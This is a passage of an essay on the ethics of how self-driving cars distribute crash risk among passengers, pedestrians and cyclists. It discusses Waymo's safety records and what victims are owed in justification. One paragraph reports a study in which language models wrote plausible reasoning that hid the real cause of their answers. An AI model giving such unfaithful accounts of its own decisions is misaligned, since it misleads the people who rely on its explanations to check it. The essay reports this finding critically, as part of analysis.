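Doctors face a similar question when two patients need the same scarce treatment and one of them contributed to their own illness. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) describes the principles that ethical frameworks for scarce treatment emphasise, such as maximising benefit, treating people equally and giving priority to the worst off. Desert is not among them, and triage normally excludes it. If it is unfair for a hospital to refuse a heavy drinker a transplant for drinking, one might think it equally unfair for a car to give a jaywalker less protection.

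The two cases differ in how the danger arose. Tom, Dick and Harry created a danger that would otherwise not have existed, and saving them would mean moving it to Sven. The drinker mainly damaged his own health and did not cause the other patient's kidney failure. But if he had not needed a kidney, the other patient could have had the available one, so he helped to create a situation in which somebody must go without. Kauppinen would have to reply that this risk to other patients was too remote for the drinker to foresee, or that addiction made his drinking less than voluntary. If neither reply works, his account implies that hospitals should sometimes give priority to the less responsible patient.

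In *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024) wrote 62 triage scenarios to test whether instructions could make a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, follow a particular decision-maker's values. Those values included both sides of the disagreement over desert, with six scenarios labelled "fairness" and twelve labelled "moral desert". They define fairness as valuing nobody more because of group membership, identity or prior actions. Someone who values moral desert favours patients with more moral merit, such as those who were hurt while helping others or were not responsible for their own injuries.

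These labels settle by definition some of what philosophers dispute. If fairness excludes prior actions, nobody can say that it is fair for Tom, Dick and Harry to bear the risk. The definition of moral desert also combines merit with responsibility for an injury, although a kind person can be responsible for injuring herself through carelessness. In one scenario, an ambulance crew has loaded an armed robber and then learns that the shop clerk he shot is in equally serious condition. The ambulance has room for only one of them. A model that researchers had instructed to value continuity of care kept the robber in the ambulance, and its response added that it was not appropriate to judge whether a patient was worthy of care. But the robber is responsible for the clerk needing an ambulance, which is a reason of liability to favor the clerk and doesn't depend on either man's worthiness.

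*ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025) uses the same scenarios in a tool for comparing differently instructed models. In one scenario, a car has injured a thief and a person who tried to stop him, and the thief's injuries are more serious. Without special instructions, the model treated the thief first because of his injuries. When the researchers set it to value moral desert highly, it treated the other person first, citing "moral merit". Both groups of researchers tested whether models follow such settings, and neither claims that desert should govern triage. A hospital that used such a system would still have to justify its choice of setting to the patient who waited.

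Hosseini and colleagues compared models with people more directly. They adapted scenarios from an earlier study in which one patient needing a kidney had no harmful habits and the other drank heavily, used drugs, smoked or ate badly. They tested 12 models in 19 configurations. On a five-point scale, people rated the second patient's responsibility for the behaviour at 4.42 on average, and the models rated it at 4.43. Yet most people chose to give the kidney to the patient with no harmful habits, while the models overwhelmingly chose to decide at random. A system trained to match the public's judgments of responsibility may therefore still make different decisions based on them.

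The researchers also varied whether the patient knew about the health risks, could easily have found out, or had no access to the information. This resembles Kauppinen's first condition, which separates the marathon runners from the men racing home. The models attributed much less responsibility to patients without access to the information, and people adjusted their judgements less than the models did. That casts some doubt on Kauppinen's claim that humans are good at recognising who is liable, and so on his suggestion that people should take the wheel where pedestrians are common. The evidence is indirect, because the participants judged patients, not pedestrians. But they were told what the patient knew, whereas a driver would have to work out what a pedestrian knew in the moment before a crash.

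## Unfair patterns across many decisions

When every vehicle in a fleet runs the same software, small differences in risk can add up for the same people, as they did for the drivers of small cars in Goodall's patent example.

Suppose self-driving cars, each with one passenger, pass cyclists on narrow roads 100 million times a year. A car can stay further from oncoming traffic by passing slightly closer to the cyclist. The table gives invented figures for 100,000 cyclists and ten million passengers.

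| | Change in risk of death per encounter | Encounters per person per year | Change in yearly risk of death | Change in deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclist | +1 in 10 million | 1,000 | +10 in 100,000 | +10 |
| Passenger | −1.1 in 10 million | 10 | −0.11 in 100,000 | −11 |

Each decision looks defensible because it lowers the total risk, and hardly anyone would object to an extra danger of 1 in 10 million. But over a year, a cyclist's risk rises about ninety times as much as a passenger's falls, because the same few people bear the added risk every time. If a cyclist complained about one encounter, the engineers could fairly reply that it made almost no difference. They can't say that about a thousand encounters a year, so they have to justify the policy as a whole.

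An unequal result does not prove that a policy is unfair. Cyclists will be in more danger than passengers under almost any policy, because they have no bodywork around them. The cyclists object that the cars could have kept the wider gap with very little disadvantage to each passenger.

### Berkey's principle

In *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic*, the philosopher Brian Berkey proposes a principle called Fair Risk Distribution. It requires manufacturers to program self-driving cars so that everyone whom motor vehicles might harm bears as equal a share of the risk as possible, unless there is a morally compelling reason to depart from equality. Berkey is mainly concerned with the years in which self-driving cars share the road with cars that people drive.

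Berkey accepts two reasons for departing from equality that concern the amount of harm. Manufacturers may do so if it makes everyone safer and, in general, if it reduces the total harm, even when some people's prospects get worse. Berkey therefore avoids the levelling-down objection, but equality then has little effect on what manufacturers may do. In the cyclists' case, the exception for total harm would allow the closer pass, because one fewer person dies each year.

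Another exception would favour pedestrians and cyclists over people in cars. Pedestrians endanger nobody by using the road, and cyclists endanger others only slightly, whereas people who travel by car impose a serious risk for their own benefit. Berkey thinks it plausible that car users should bear more of the danger in return. If so, it may be wrong for a car to swerve into one pedestrian even when nothing else would protect several passengers. This suggests that the option with less total harm is not always the right one, though Berkey does not fully defend the view or give a rule for how much extra harm it could justify.

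He expects equality to conflict with minimising total harm only rarely. Nobody can predict who will be where in a crash, so a policy of minimising harm should give everyone roughly the same prospects. He mentions one exception, a person who always drives along a particular road in the same direction. His argument seems right for two people who own similar cars. It is much less convincing for people who always travel differently, such as the walkers in the hypothetical city, who knew which group they were in.

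In Berkey's main example, Cliffside Road, a bus carrying a driver and thirty passengers swerves around an animal into the inner lane, just as a self-driving car with one occupant comes round the bend towards it. If the car stays in its lane, the bus driver will almost certainly swerve back, and the bus will then have about a 90 per cent chance of going over the cliff and killing everyone on board. If the car drives into the cliff wall instead, its occupant has about a 10 per cent risk of death and, if he survives, a 50 per cent risk of serious injury. The bus then has about a 99 per cent chance of carrying on safely.

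Staying in the lane leads to about 28 expected deaths (0.9 × 31). Driving into the wall leads to at most about 0.4, with 0.1 for the car's occupant and up to 0.01 × 31 for the people on the bus. A car that always puts its occupants first would still stay in its lane.

The case is a strong objection to such cars, but it is weak evidence for Fair Risk Distribution in particular, because a car that minimised total deaths would also hit the wall, as would one that minimised the highest risk to any individual. To show that equality matters in its own right, Berkey would need a case where the fairer policy does not also save more lives.

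His second example, Country Road, shows that a vehicle can cause deaths in a collision it isn't part of. A self-driving SUV is about to hit a stopped car with two people in it. It could drive into a concrete wall, which would give its occupant a 2 per cent risk of death and a 30 per cent risk of serious injury. Or it could cut across the road to the far shoulder, where its occupant would probably be unhurt. But an approaching truck would then have about a 70 per cent chance of hitting the stopped car, and a 90 per cent chance of killing both people if it did. The two people would therefore have a 63 per cent chance of dying, and a safety record that counted only the SUV's own collisions would leave out their deaths.

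### How risk could move onto poorer people

Berkey argues that self-driving cars will probably be luxuries at first, so the people in ordinary cars will on average be poorer. If self-driving cars protect their occupants first whenever an accident is unavoidable, they will shift danger from richer people to poorer ones, even if no engineer intends this and the cars have no data on anyone's income.

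Berkey imagines that self-driving cars have 70 per cent fewer accidents than ordinary ones. When the two kinds collide, people in the ordinary cars die five times as often as people in the self-driving cars and are seriously injured three times as often. The people in ordinary cars have below-average incomes, those in self-driving cars have six-figure incomes, and money is the main reason they travel in different kinds of car. Berkey finds this result unacceptable if the manufacturers could have spread the risk more equally without causing more deaths.

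Berkey would accept that people who switch to a safer type of car have earned some priority by making the roads safer for everyone, if both types cost the same. Someone who kept driving an ordinary car would then be choosing to endanger others more than necessary. But a person who cannot afford the safer car has not made that choice. This fits Scanlon's idea that a complaint is weaker when the person making it had a fair chance to avoid the harm. Drivers who cannot afford the safer car had no such chance, so their complaint is not weakened in this way.

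How far the argument applies depends on prices. Waymo sells rides, not cars, so passengers don't need to be able to afford an autonomous car. Berkey foresaw this and thought that using such rides for every journey would cost more than running an ordinary car, at least for a while. He concedes that if rides became cheap quickly, the inequality might be smaller than he suggests.

### Large SUVs and the comparison with today

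Berkey first considers the objection that manufacturers already sell safety to the rich. A large SUV protects the people inside it and is more dangerous than a typical car to everyone it hits, yet few people think it wrong to sell one. He replies that there is something troubling about such sales, and that relative safety on the road should not be for sale. He suspects that people overlook the problem because making a product safer for its buyer usually harms nobody else. They may also notice that one company's refusal to make SUVs would achieve little while its competitors kept selling them.

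Some readers will find it easier to give up Berkey's principle than to condemn SUVs. They could still object to cars programmed to put their occupants first. An SUV endangers other people because it is heavy and tall, but its buyer may want it for towing or for a large family. A rule for protecting a car's occupants at other people's expense has no other use.

The second, more serious objection is that self-driving cars that favoured their occupants might still be so much safer than human drivers that everybody gained. If buyers refused any other kind, insisting on fairness would leave everyone with today's dangers. Berkey agrees that society should accept the unfair cars if those were the only two options. He doubts that they are, because buyers who understood how much safer the cars were should want one even if it did not put them first.

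Suppose, for example, that a driver's yearly risk of death is 10 in 100,000 in an ordinary car, 3 in a self-driving car that treats everyone alike, and 2 in one that puts its occupants first. A buyer who rejected the impartial car and kept an ordinary one would give up a reduction of 7 in 100,000 because it could have been 8.

Berkey's worry comes from a 2016 study of Americans by Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan, in which most participants preferred to buy a car that protected its occupants. They were answering questions about a product not yet for sale. People do not always reason this way, and the Germans whom Krügel and Uhl later asked about small risks were more generous. Neither study shows what people do when they can get into a driverless car.

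People's behaviour since then gives Berkey some support. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, report that Waymo opened its robotaxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, and that its driverless mileage there grew from 74,000 miles that year to 20.9 million in 2024. Many people are therefore willing to ride in a self-driving car. But they may assume the car would put them first, and they might mind if they learned otherwise.

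Berkey argues that every manufacturer has a duty not to be the first to sell cars that systematically favour their occupants. Once one company breaks that duty, he thinks it is probably permissible for others to do the same, because buyers would go to the offender anyway and refusing would protect nobody. This is surprisingly lenient, since a company that refused would keep some of its customers, and its cars would treat other road users fairly in every crash. Someone injured by the second company's car also has the same complaint as someone injured by the first company's. Ideally, Berkey would have the law settle the matter for all manufacturers at once, as the European rules against favouring occupants now do.

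### Why a lower total does not excuse moving risk

In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024), the engineer Philip Koopman and the legal scholar William Widen make a broader case against judging self-driving cars by total harm alone. They accept that the cars should cause no more harm than human drivers do, but deny that this is enough. In one of their examples, total deaths fall by half, but every person harmed is a child getting on or off a school bus. In another, which they take from Goodall, a car kills 1,000 fewer occupants and 100 more pedestrians.

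Koopman and Widen use the term "risk transfer" for cases where total harm falls but an identifiable group is worse off than it was with comparable human drivers. They think this is especially hard to accept when the group is already vulnerable, such as children, elderly people, road workers, cyclists or people with disabilities. Courts do not excuse a drunk driver for killing someone on the grounds that he had driven perfectly for forty years, and Koopman and Widen likewise see no reason to excuse a computer's negligent driving because of the lives it has saved elsewhere.

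Much of their argument is a prediction about what the public will tolerate, which is different from what could be justified to the people who die. But the cyclist's complaint at the junction supports the same conclusion. In Goodall's example, pedestrians as a group have worse prospects and the benefit goes to people in cars, so a pedestrian has no reason based on her own position to accept the change, even though it saves 900 lives overall.

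An expert group that advised the European Commission turned this into a rule in its 2020 report on the ethics of connected and automated vehicles. Its first recommendation, as Koopman and Widen summarise it, is that no category of road user should face more harm than before, even if total harm falls. Read strictly, the rule would forbid a car that saved 1,000 occupants and killed one additional pedestrian, which seems too great a sacrifice. The rule also depends on how officials define the categories. If they divide road users finely enough, some small group will face more harm by chance.

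The rule works better as a demand on designers. If they could change Goodall's car so that it saved 900 occupants and killed no additional pedestrians, the net saving would still be 900 lives, and they would have no good reason to keep the original design. If the change reduced the net saving by fifty lives, they would have to decide whether sparing a hundred pedestrians an added danger was worth that loss, and they could not decide this from the total alone.

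Koopman and Widen also suggest a constraint for emergencies. Once a car predicts that it will harm somebody, it may try to reduce that harm but may not harm anyone who was not already in danger on its current path. At the junction, the car would brake without harming the cyclist. But in Cliffside Road, the constraint seems to forbid hitting the wall, because the car's occupant would otherwise have been safe. About 28 people would die on average as a result. Koopman and Widen admit that the constraint may not produce the best result and offer it as a defensible rule until people agree on a better one. The constraint would be more defensible if it protected only people outside the car.

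### People whom the car detects less well

Risk can also shift onto a group because the car's software detects its members less reliably. Koopman and Widen's list of groups to protect includes people with darker skin and people who wear distinctive ethnic clothing. The list covers groups that manufacturers should check and contains no measurements.

One standard way of judging a detector, which Chan and colleagues explain, is its recall, the share of the people present that it finds. An average can hide large differences in recall. Take an invented detector in a city where 5 per cent of pedestrians are children:

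| | Adults found | Children found | All pedestrians found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before an update | 98% | 94% | 97.8% |
| After the update | 98.5% | 90% | 98.1% |

Engineers who looked only at the last column would install the update, even though it makes the software overlook ten children in a hundred instead of six. The same thing could happen to people with a particular skin tone, or to people walking at night, whenever they make up a small part of the test data. Chan and colleagues note that ethical problems can arise from the mix of examples in the training data and the weight that training gives to each type of object.

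Assumptions about where people walk can put some of them at greater risk. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian at night. Koopman and Widen report several causes, including an inattentive test driver, defects in the tracking software, and a built-in assumption that pedestrians cross only at official crossings. That assumption made the car more dangerous to anyone who crossed elsewhere, which in a district with few crossings could be almost everyone.

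A car may still avoid hitting a person it overlooks in one image. Cars also use radar, ultrasonic sensors and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, but Chan and colleagues studied only cameras. A gap found in a camera test may therefore be smaller, or absent, in the complete car. To find out, testers would have to compare how the whole system responds to people of different ages and skin tones, in daylight and in the dark.

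### What the crash records show

Waymo's crash records are a first test of whether driverless cars have moved risk onto people outside them. The company compares how often its cars crash with estimates of how often human drivers would have crashed over the same distance. Quartz (2026) reports that the latest comparison covers more than 220 million miles in five cities, up to March 2026. Waymo publishes the percentage reductions and the number of crashes avoided, which together give the approximate number of crashes that occurred.

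| Injury crashes involving | Reduction | Expected with human drivers | Waymo's cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 93% | 82 | 6 |
| Cyclists | 84% | 57 | 9 |
| Motorcyclists | 84% | 38 | 6 |
| Anyone | 82% | 862 | 155 |

These figures are evidence against risk transfer. All three groups outside the car did better than they would have with human drivers, and pedestrians gained the most. Subtracting the first three rows from the last leaves about 134 crashes where human drivers would have had about 685, a reduction of 80 per cent. Nearly all of these crashes would have injured only people in vehicles. An earlier Waymo study, which the company says a peer-reviewed journal has accepted, found a similar pattern over 56.7 million miles, with reductions of 92 per cent for pedestrians and 82 per cent for both cyclists and motorcyclists.

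One obvious worry is that Waymo is assessing its own safety. Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, checked its record independently. They read the reports that companies must file with the federal road-safety regulator and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68 per cent below that of human drivers. ConsumerAffairs (2026) adds that there were 81 per cent fewer injury crashes per mile.

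The check also applies to a subtler form of risk transfer. Koopman and Widen imagine robotaxis that brake so unexpectedly that other drivers keep running into them, while the company truthfully blames the driver behind. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars were rear-ended 40 per cent less often than human-driven cars, and rear-ended the vehicle in front 91 per cent less often.

The outside check is not fully independent, because only Waymo knows how far its cars have driven. It is still a preprint, and its data end in December 2024. It also compares Waymo's cars with all human-driven vehicles, including old ones. Koopman and Widen warn that new equipment such as automatic emergency braking can make a fleet look safe even if the computer drives worse than a person would in the same car. Equipment may explain some of the 68 per cent difference, but it is unlikely to explain all of it.

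Empty cars complicate the comparison between people inside and outside vehicles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), a preprint on crashes reported by all American operators, finds that nobody was aboard in 52 per cent of driverless crashes. Among the crashes it compares, somebody was hurt in 44 per cent of those where the driverless car had passengers and 14 per cent of those where it was empty. Part of the improvement for people in vehicles therefore comes from cars having no passengers to injure. The absence of passengers doesn't protect pedestrians, so the improvement for pedestrians is, if anything, more impressive.

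The records are much less informative about other matters. Koopman and Widen put the American death rate at about one per 74 million miles, so human drivers would have caused only about three deaths over the distance Waymo's cars covered, too few to compare by type of road user. The categories also don't separate children from adults or one skin tone from another. Teoh and colleagues mention a federal investigation into a crash where a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old in a school zone and caused minor injuries. One crash doesn't establish a pattern, but a total for all pedestrians would not reveal a pattern among children if there were one. Other operators publish little or no mileage, so outsiders can't calculate comparable rates for them.

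Low crash rates also don't show how a car chooses between people when it cannot avoid a crash. A company could reduce pedestrian injuries by 93 per cent through careful driving and still have a policy of protecting its passengers in the few cases that remain, and six crashes are too few to show whether it does.

### Correcting the inequality that already exists

Even if driverless cars made every group safer, people on foot could remain in more danger than people in cars. In its fifth recommendation, the European expert group therefore calls for vehicles to adapt their behaviour to redress existing inequalities in risk. A car may drive differently around pedestrians and cyclists because they have less protection. For example, it might slow down earlier near a crossing or wait longer before overtaking a bicycle.

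Equal consideration allows this, and the burden on passengers is usually very small. The recommendation is harder to apply in an emergency, where protecting a pedestrian may put a passenger at serious risk, even though the passenger is not responsible for the general dangers of walking.

Officials would also need to decide how to measure the inequality. Suppose that walking causes 10 deaths per billion miles and riding in a car causes 2. Walking is then five times as dangerous per mile. But if people walk at 3 miles an hour and ride at 20, walking causes 30 deaths per billion hours and riding causes 40, so passengers seem to need help more. Both comparisons are correct, but risk per journey may be the fairest basis, since both groups are usually trying to get somewhere. However, walkers make shorter journeys and often have no other way to travel.

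The expert group and Berkey have different reasons for protecting people outside cars, and the difference matters for motorcyclists. A motorcyclist is very exposed, so the expert group's reason, correcting unequal vulnerability, supports giving him extra room. He also rides a heavy machine at speed and can kill a pedestrian, which on Berkey's view weakens his claim to special protection. In ordinary traffic a car can give him the room anyway, since doing so is almost no burden. If the car has to endanger either him or a pedestrian, Berkey's reason favours the pedestrian, while vulnerability alone may not favour either.

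## What affected people must be told, and what they are owed

Suppose the car at the junction swerves and the cyclist survives. The cyclist will want an explanation of what caused the swerve and a justification, meaning the reasons for thinking it was acceptable. If dirt on a sensor hid the cyclist from the car, that would fully explain the swerve without justifying it. A swerve caused by a bug could also be the best option available.

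*Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (Suryana, Calvert and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes normative reasons, which justify an action, from motivational reasons, which move somebody to act. The cyclist needs the two to match. If a company defends the swerve with a good reason that didn't influence the car, the cyclist has no assurance that the car will respond to that reason next time.

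In *What We Owe to Decision-Subjects*, David Grant, Jeff Behrends and John Basl argue that decision-makers owe people more than information. They also owe them consideration, which means finding out the relevant facts and responding to them properly. A lender who refuses a loan on the advice of an opaque system may violate this duty, because the lender cannot tell what the system responded to. A well-written letter afterwards would not repair that failure. In a crash, nobody has time to consider a cyclist individually, so the people who set the vehicle's policy have to consider everyone who might be in the cyclist's position.

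In *Transparency as Design Publicity*, Michele Loi, Andrea Ferrario and Eleonora Viganò propose "design publicity", which requires the people responsible for a system to publish its goal, how they measure success, and evidence of how well it performs. They argue that if the goal and the level of success are justifiable and the system is used consistently, its individual decisions are justified too, including those based on mistaken predictions. The proposal suits crash policies, which people choose long before any crash. But the cyclist could accept all the evidence that the car minimises total risk and still object to that goal.

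Seth Lazar argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* that people with power owe explanations to their whole political community, whose members must be able to tell whether that power is legitimate. A cyclist killed in a crash, unlike a loan applicant, cannot receive a justification, but on Lazar's view other citizens could still demand one.

### Who owes the justification

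The car can only supply a record. It has no duties, so it can't owe anyone a justification. That has to come from the maker, the operator or the regulator. The maker chose the policy, the operator decided to run the car on that road at that hour, and the regulator allowed both. One company may be both maker and operator, as Waymo largely is. When the maker and operator are separate, all three parties can refer the cyclist to one another.

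Whoever made a choice should have to defend it. The maker should defend the rule for choosing between manoeuvres, the operator the route and the maintenance, and the regulator any rule it imposed or approved. The operator should also have to reply first and hand over the record, because it is the party an injured person can most easily identify. Otherwise the injured person would have to work out how the companies had divided their responsibilities before asking anything.

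In *Autonomous Driving and Public Reason*, Claudia Brändle and Michael Schmidt argue that the regulator's reasons should also rest on moral beliefs that citizens share, which public reasoning then organises into principles. They start from Rawls's observation that reasonable citizens hold incompatible religions and philosophies, and conclude that a policy for everyone's roads should not depend on any one of these doctrines.

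On this view, a regulator could not tell the cyclist that the swerve was right because utilitarianism is true. It could say that every death matters equally and that the policy prevents deaths. But the cyclist could reply, in equally public terms, that nobody should bear a much greater danger than necessary. Public reason rules out some bad answers, but a legislature or regulator would still have to settle this disagreement openly.

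### A justification for the cyclist

Whoever replies to the cyclist should include at least the following:

- the options the car had, and each person's risk under them as estimated at the time
- the rule that selected one option
- why the rule put this person in danger and not somebody else
- evidence that the cars apply the rule in the same way to other people
- a way to contest the facts, the decision and the rule

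The estimates must come from the time of the decision, because the outcome doesn't show how large the risk was. After a vehicle swerves to minimize total risk, a company might write the following letter. The audit in it is invented for this example.

> When a pedestrian stepped out, our car could brake, swerve towards you, hit a barrier or spin. It estimated the risk of death from each manoeuvre. Braking carried a risk of 24 per cent for the pedestrian and 1 per cent for our passenger. Hitting the barrier carried a risk of 12 per cent for our passenger and 6 per cent each for you and the pedestrian. Spinning carried a risk of 13 per cent for each of all three of you, and swerving carried a risk of 18 per cent for you and 2 per cent for our passenger. Our cars choose the manoeuvre with the lowest total risk, which here was swerving. You bore most of that risk because you were riding beside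 the car. Your age, sex and other personal characteristics played no part. An outside auditor replayed 400 recorded emergencies and found that our cars followed this rule in 396. You may inspect the record and ask the regulator to review the decision or the rule.

The letter is honest and contains everything on the list. The cyclist can still object that hitting the barrier would have added only 0.04 expected deaths and would have cut the highest individual risk from 18 per cent to 12. The company might reply that 0.04 means four more deaths in a hundred such emergencies, and that the passenger's risk would have risen from 2 per cent to 12.

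The cyclist has a good response to that too. Swerving raised the cyclist's risk by 12 percentage points compared with hitting the barrier. Hitting the barrier instead would have raised the passenger's risk by 10 points and the pedestrian's by 6. Each of those increases is smaller than the cyclist's, and the company gets a larger figure only by adding them together. It may think adding them is right, but the letter gives the cyclist no reason to agree.

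A letter can contain everything on the list without justifying the decision, but it still helps the cyclist find the weak point in the company's argument. If the company had written only that the car took the safest available action, the cyclist would never have learned about the barrier. The letter should also have given the margin of error. If each total could be wrong by 5 points, the car's estimates could not establish that swerving had the lower total, and the company's only argument for endangering the cyclist would be even weaker.

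### Whether a learned system can give its real reasons

The letter is accurate only if the car estimated four sets of risks and applied a rule to them. Geisslinger and colleagues' planner does roughly this, using a formula that engineers can read. A network that turns camera images directly into steering commands may never represent a barrier as an option or calculate an 18 per cent risk. In that case, the same letter from its maker would mostly describe calculations the car never made.

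Engineers could train a second program to describe what the car did, but its description could be plausible and still be false. Miles Turpin and colleagues demonstrated this for language models in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave models worked examples of multiple-choice questions in which the correct answer was always option A. The models then tended to choose A even when it was wrong, and wrote reasoning that supported A without mentioning the pattern. The models in this experiment were only answering questions, but the same thing could happen with any program that produces reasons separately from decisions.

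An investigator can test such an account by replaying the recorded scene with one fact changed. If the car swerved because that had the lowest total risk, it should stop swerving when another option has a lower total. Raising the cyclist's risk from 18 to 25 per cent would bring the total for swerving to 27, against 24 for hitting the barrier. A car that still swerved would not be following the rule in the letter. Many such tests could show that a network behaves as though it followed a rule, even if nobody can find the rule inside it. They would give less assurance about situations unlike those tested, and crashes are often unusual.

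Research by Suryana and colleagues suggests what to vary in such tests. They apply the tracking condition, under which an automated system should respond to the relevant human reasons. They asked 18 experts, 12 from universities and 6 from industry, what a car should consider when planning a manoeuvre, and sorted the answers into 13 categories. The experts also considered a case in which a commuter must reach a meeting on time, but the car is behind a cyclist going at half its speed. Solid double yellow lines forbid overtaking, and the opposite lane is empty.

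The experts consistently put safety first, but were more flexible about traffic rules and weighed efficiency, comfort and public acceptance against one another. A tester could therefore check that the car gives a cyclist no less room when its passenger is late. This would show whether the car responds to reasons that experts endorse, but not that cyclists have to accept those reasons, since the researchers chose interviewees for their expertise in automated vehicles, not because they would be put at risk.

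**Training on preferences.** A proposal from August 2026 would have the car learn its ethics from people's choices. Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *The Ethical Decision Head*, designed a component that takes over when braking can't prevent a collision, and either keeps the car on course or swerves it left or right. They wrote 200 scenarios and used 160 for training and 40 for testing. Two people from a college population, neither with formal training in ethical theory, compared pairs of manoeuvres and picked the more ethical one. From these choices, a reward model learned to give each manoeuvre a score *R*, using the formula

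probability that a rater prefers A to B = σ(*R*(A) − *R*(B))

where σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If two manoeuvres have equal scores, the probability is a half, and it rises towards 1 as A's score pulls ahead. The component then learned to choose manoeuvres that earned a high reward. The raters' preferences made up 70 per cent of the reward, and fixed safety terms made up the rest.

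The researchers checked the component against a rule of minimising pedestrian casualties, and it agreed with the rule in only 42.5 per cent of the test scenarios. When they trained it on a reward they had designed instead of the raters' preferences, agreement peaked at 90.3 per cent. They conclude that the raters favoured self-sacrifice over saving the most people, and that the component learned to do the same.

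That conclusion seems too strong. The component sometimes swerved right but never left, although left was the correct answer in half of the scenarios. Neither admiration for sacrifice nor reluctance to intervene would obviously make people object to swerving in only one direction. The researchers also report that the reward model overfitted, meaning it learned accidental features of the raters' choices, so the component may have learned something that neither rater believed. Mbrice and colleagues acknowledge that two raters are too few to show what people in general prefer.

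If such a car hit the cyclist, its maker could truthfully explain that a network had learned from two people's choices how to score swerves, but that would not justify the decision. Recruiting thousands of raters would make the scores more stable, but the maker would then be citing a majority's preference, which would not justify the harm to the person who loses. A score learned from comparisons also comes with no stated reason that the cyclist could dispute. If the car had followed a rule of minimising casualties, the cyclist could have raised the objection about the barrier.

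These difficulties favour using an explicit rule to decide who bears a danger, even if learned networks handle perception and prediction. But if a car controlled entirely by learned networks were much safer, insisting on a readable rule could mean more deaths. The car's maker would then have to rely on replayed scenes and published results, and should tell the cyclist that nobody knows exactly why the car swerved.

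### Arguments written before deployment

A company that has to give its reasons before any crash cannot tailor them to the victim. Safety engineers already give their reasons in advance, in documents called assurance cases, which set out a claim, the argument for it and the supporting evidence. British offshore operators had to adopt them after the explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988. In *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*, Porter, Habli and colleagues (2022) extend the method from safety to ethics.

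One paper applies the contractualist test to the decision to deploy a system, using as its example an imaginary robotaxi service that runs from a city's main railway station. It lists the people affected, including passengers, pedestrians, residents and human taxi drivers. It records the benefits to each group, the remaining risks, and any limits on people's control over their own lives, and then examines how these are distributed.

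A distribution of risks and benefits fails immediately if any group bears risk without any benefit. A group that bears risk for only a minimal benefit must receive more benefits or some compensation. The service also must not entrench existing inequalities, for example by making affordable travel harder for poorer residents to find. Finally, specialists and affected people, or representatives they trust, revise the plan until everyone can endorse it without making an unpalatable compromise.

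This demanding standard would have exposed the cyclist's objection earlier, because a cyclists' representative who saw the junction table before deployment could have asked why the car would not hit the barrier. The early tests would not have caught the problem, because cyclists gain something if robotaxis drive more safely than people. They are therefore not a group that only bears risk, even if another policy would treat them much better. The outcome depends on the final discussion, which Porter and colleagues worry the richest and most powerful parties could dominate.

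They also leave responsibility for harm to a separate argument, so a completed case would not establish who must answer the cyclist. A company's reasons for deploying a service do not show what one of its cars did on a particular day, so the cyclist still needs the record of the crash, which investigators can compare with what the company promised.

### Waymo's statement about the Santa Monica crash

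On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a child near a primary school in Santa Monica, California. The company told the federal road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the same day. It made a public statement five days later, which was how the wider public first heard of the crash, according to Semafor's *Waymo strikes child in first reported human accident* (2026).

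Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports that a young pedestrian suddenly came out from behind a tall SUV. The car detected the pedestrian immediately and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. According to Waymo's peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the pedestrian at about 14 mph. Waymo concludes that the event demonstrates the value of its safety systems.

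Two federal documents provide a check. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) opened the regulator's investigation. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) is a preliminary account from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes to recommend safety improvements.

| | Waymo's statement | Federal documents |
|---|---|---|
| Person hit | A young pedestrian | A nine-year-old pupil |
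| Place | Santa Monica | A school zone with a 25-mph limit, about 40 feet past the end of a 15-mph one |
| Time | Friday 23 January | About 8:30 that morning, during school drop-off |
| Surroundings | A tall SUV | A queue of cars, double-parked vehicles, other children and a crossing guard |
| Car's speed | About 17 mph, then under 6 at contact | 17 mph before it braked |
| Injuries | None mentioned; the pedestrian stood up and walked to the pavement | Minor |

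The documents support most of what Waymo reported. The car was below the speed limit where it hit the child, and it braked. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026) reports that witnesses called the emergency services, but the NTSB confirms Waymo's claim that the company called them. Waymo is the only source for the speed at contact and the comparison with a human driver.

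The details Waymo left out change which of the car's decisions needs defending. Braking hard was plainly right once the child appeared, and NTSB notes that the car was empty, so braking endangered no passenger. But the earlier decision to travel at 17 mph past a queue of cars outside a school does need defending. NHTSA is accordingly investigating whether the car was cautious enough given the school, the hour and the children nearby, and whether it kept to the speed limits.

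Waymo's comparison cannot settle that, because it appears to give the human driver the same approach speed. An attentive person who saw children getting out of cars might have been driving more slowly. With constant braking over a fixed distance, the square of a car's speed falls by a fixed amount. Slowing from 17 mph to 6 mph reduces the square by 17² − 6², or 253. By this rough calculation, a car that braked equally hard over the same distance would have stopped before reaching the child if it had approached at less than √253, or about 16 mph.

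This calculation uses Waymo's rounded figures and assumes that the child stepped out when the car was the same distance away. It shows that a very slightly lower approach speed might have prevented the collision without making any passenger late, though it doesn't prove that the car was going too fast. Waymo could have explained why it thought 17 mph was right for that street at that hour, or said that it was reviewing the speed.

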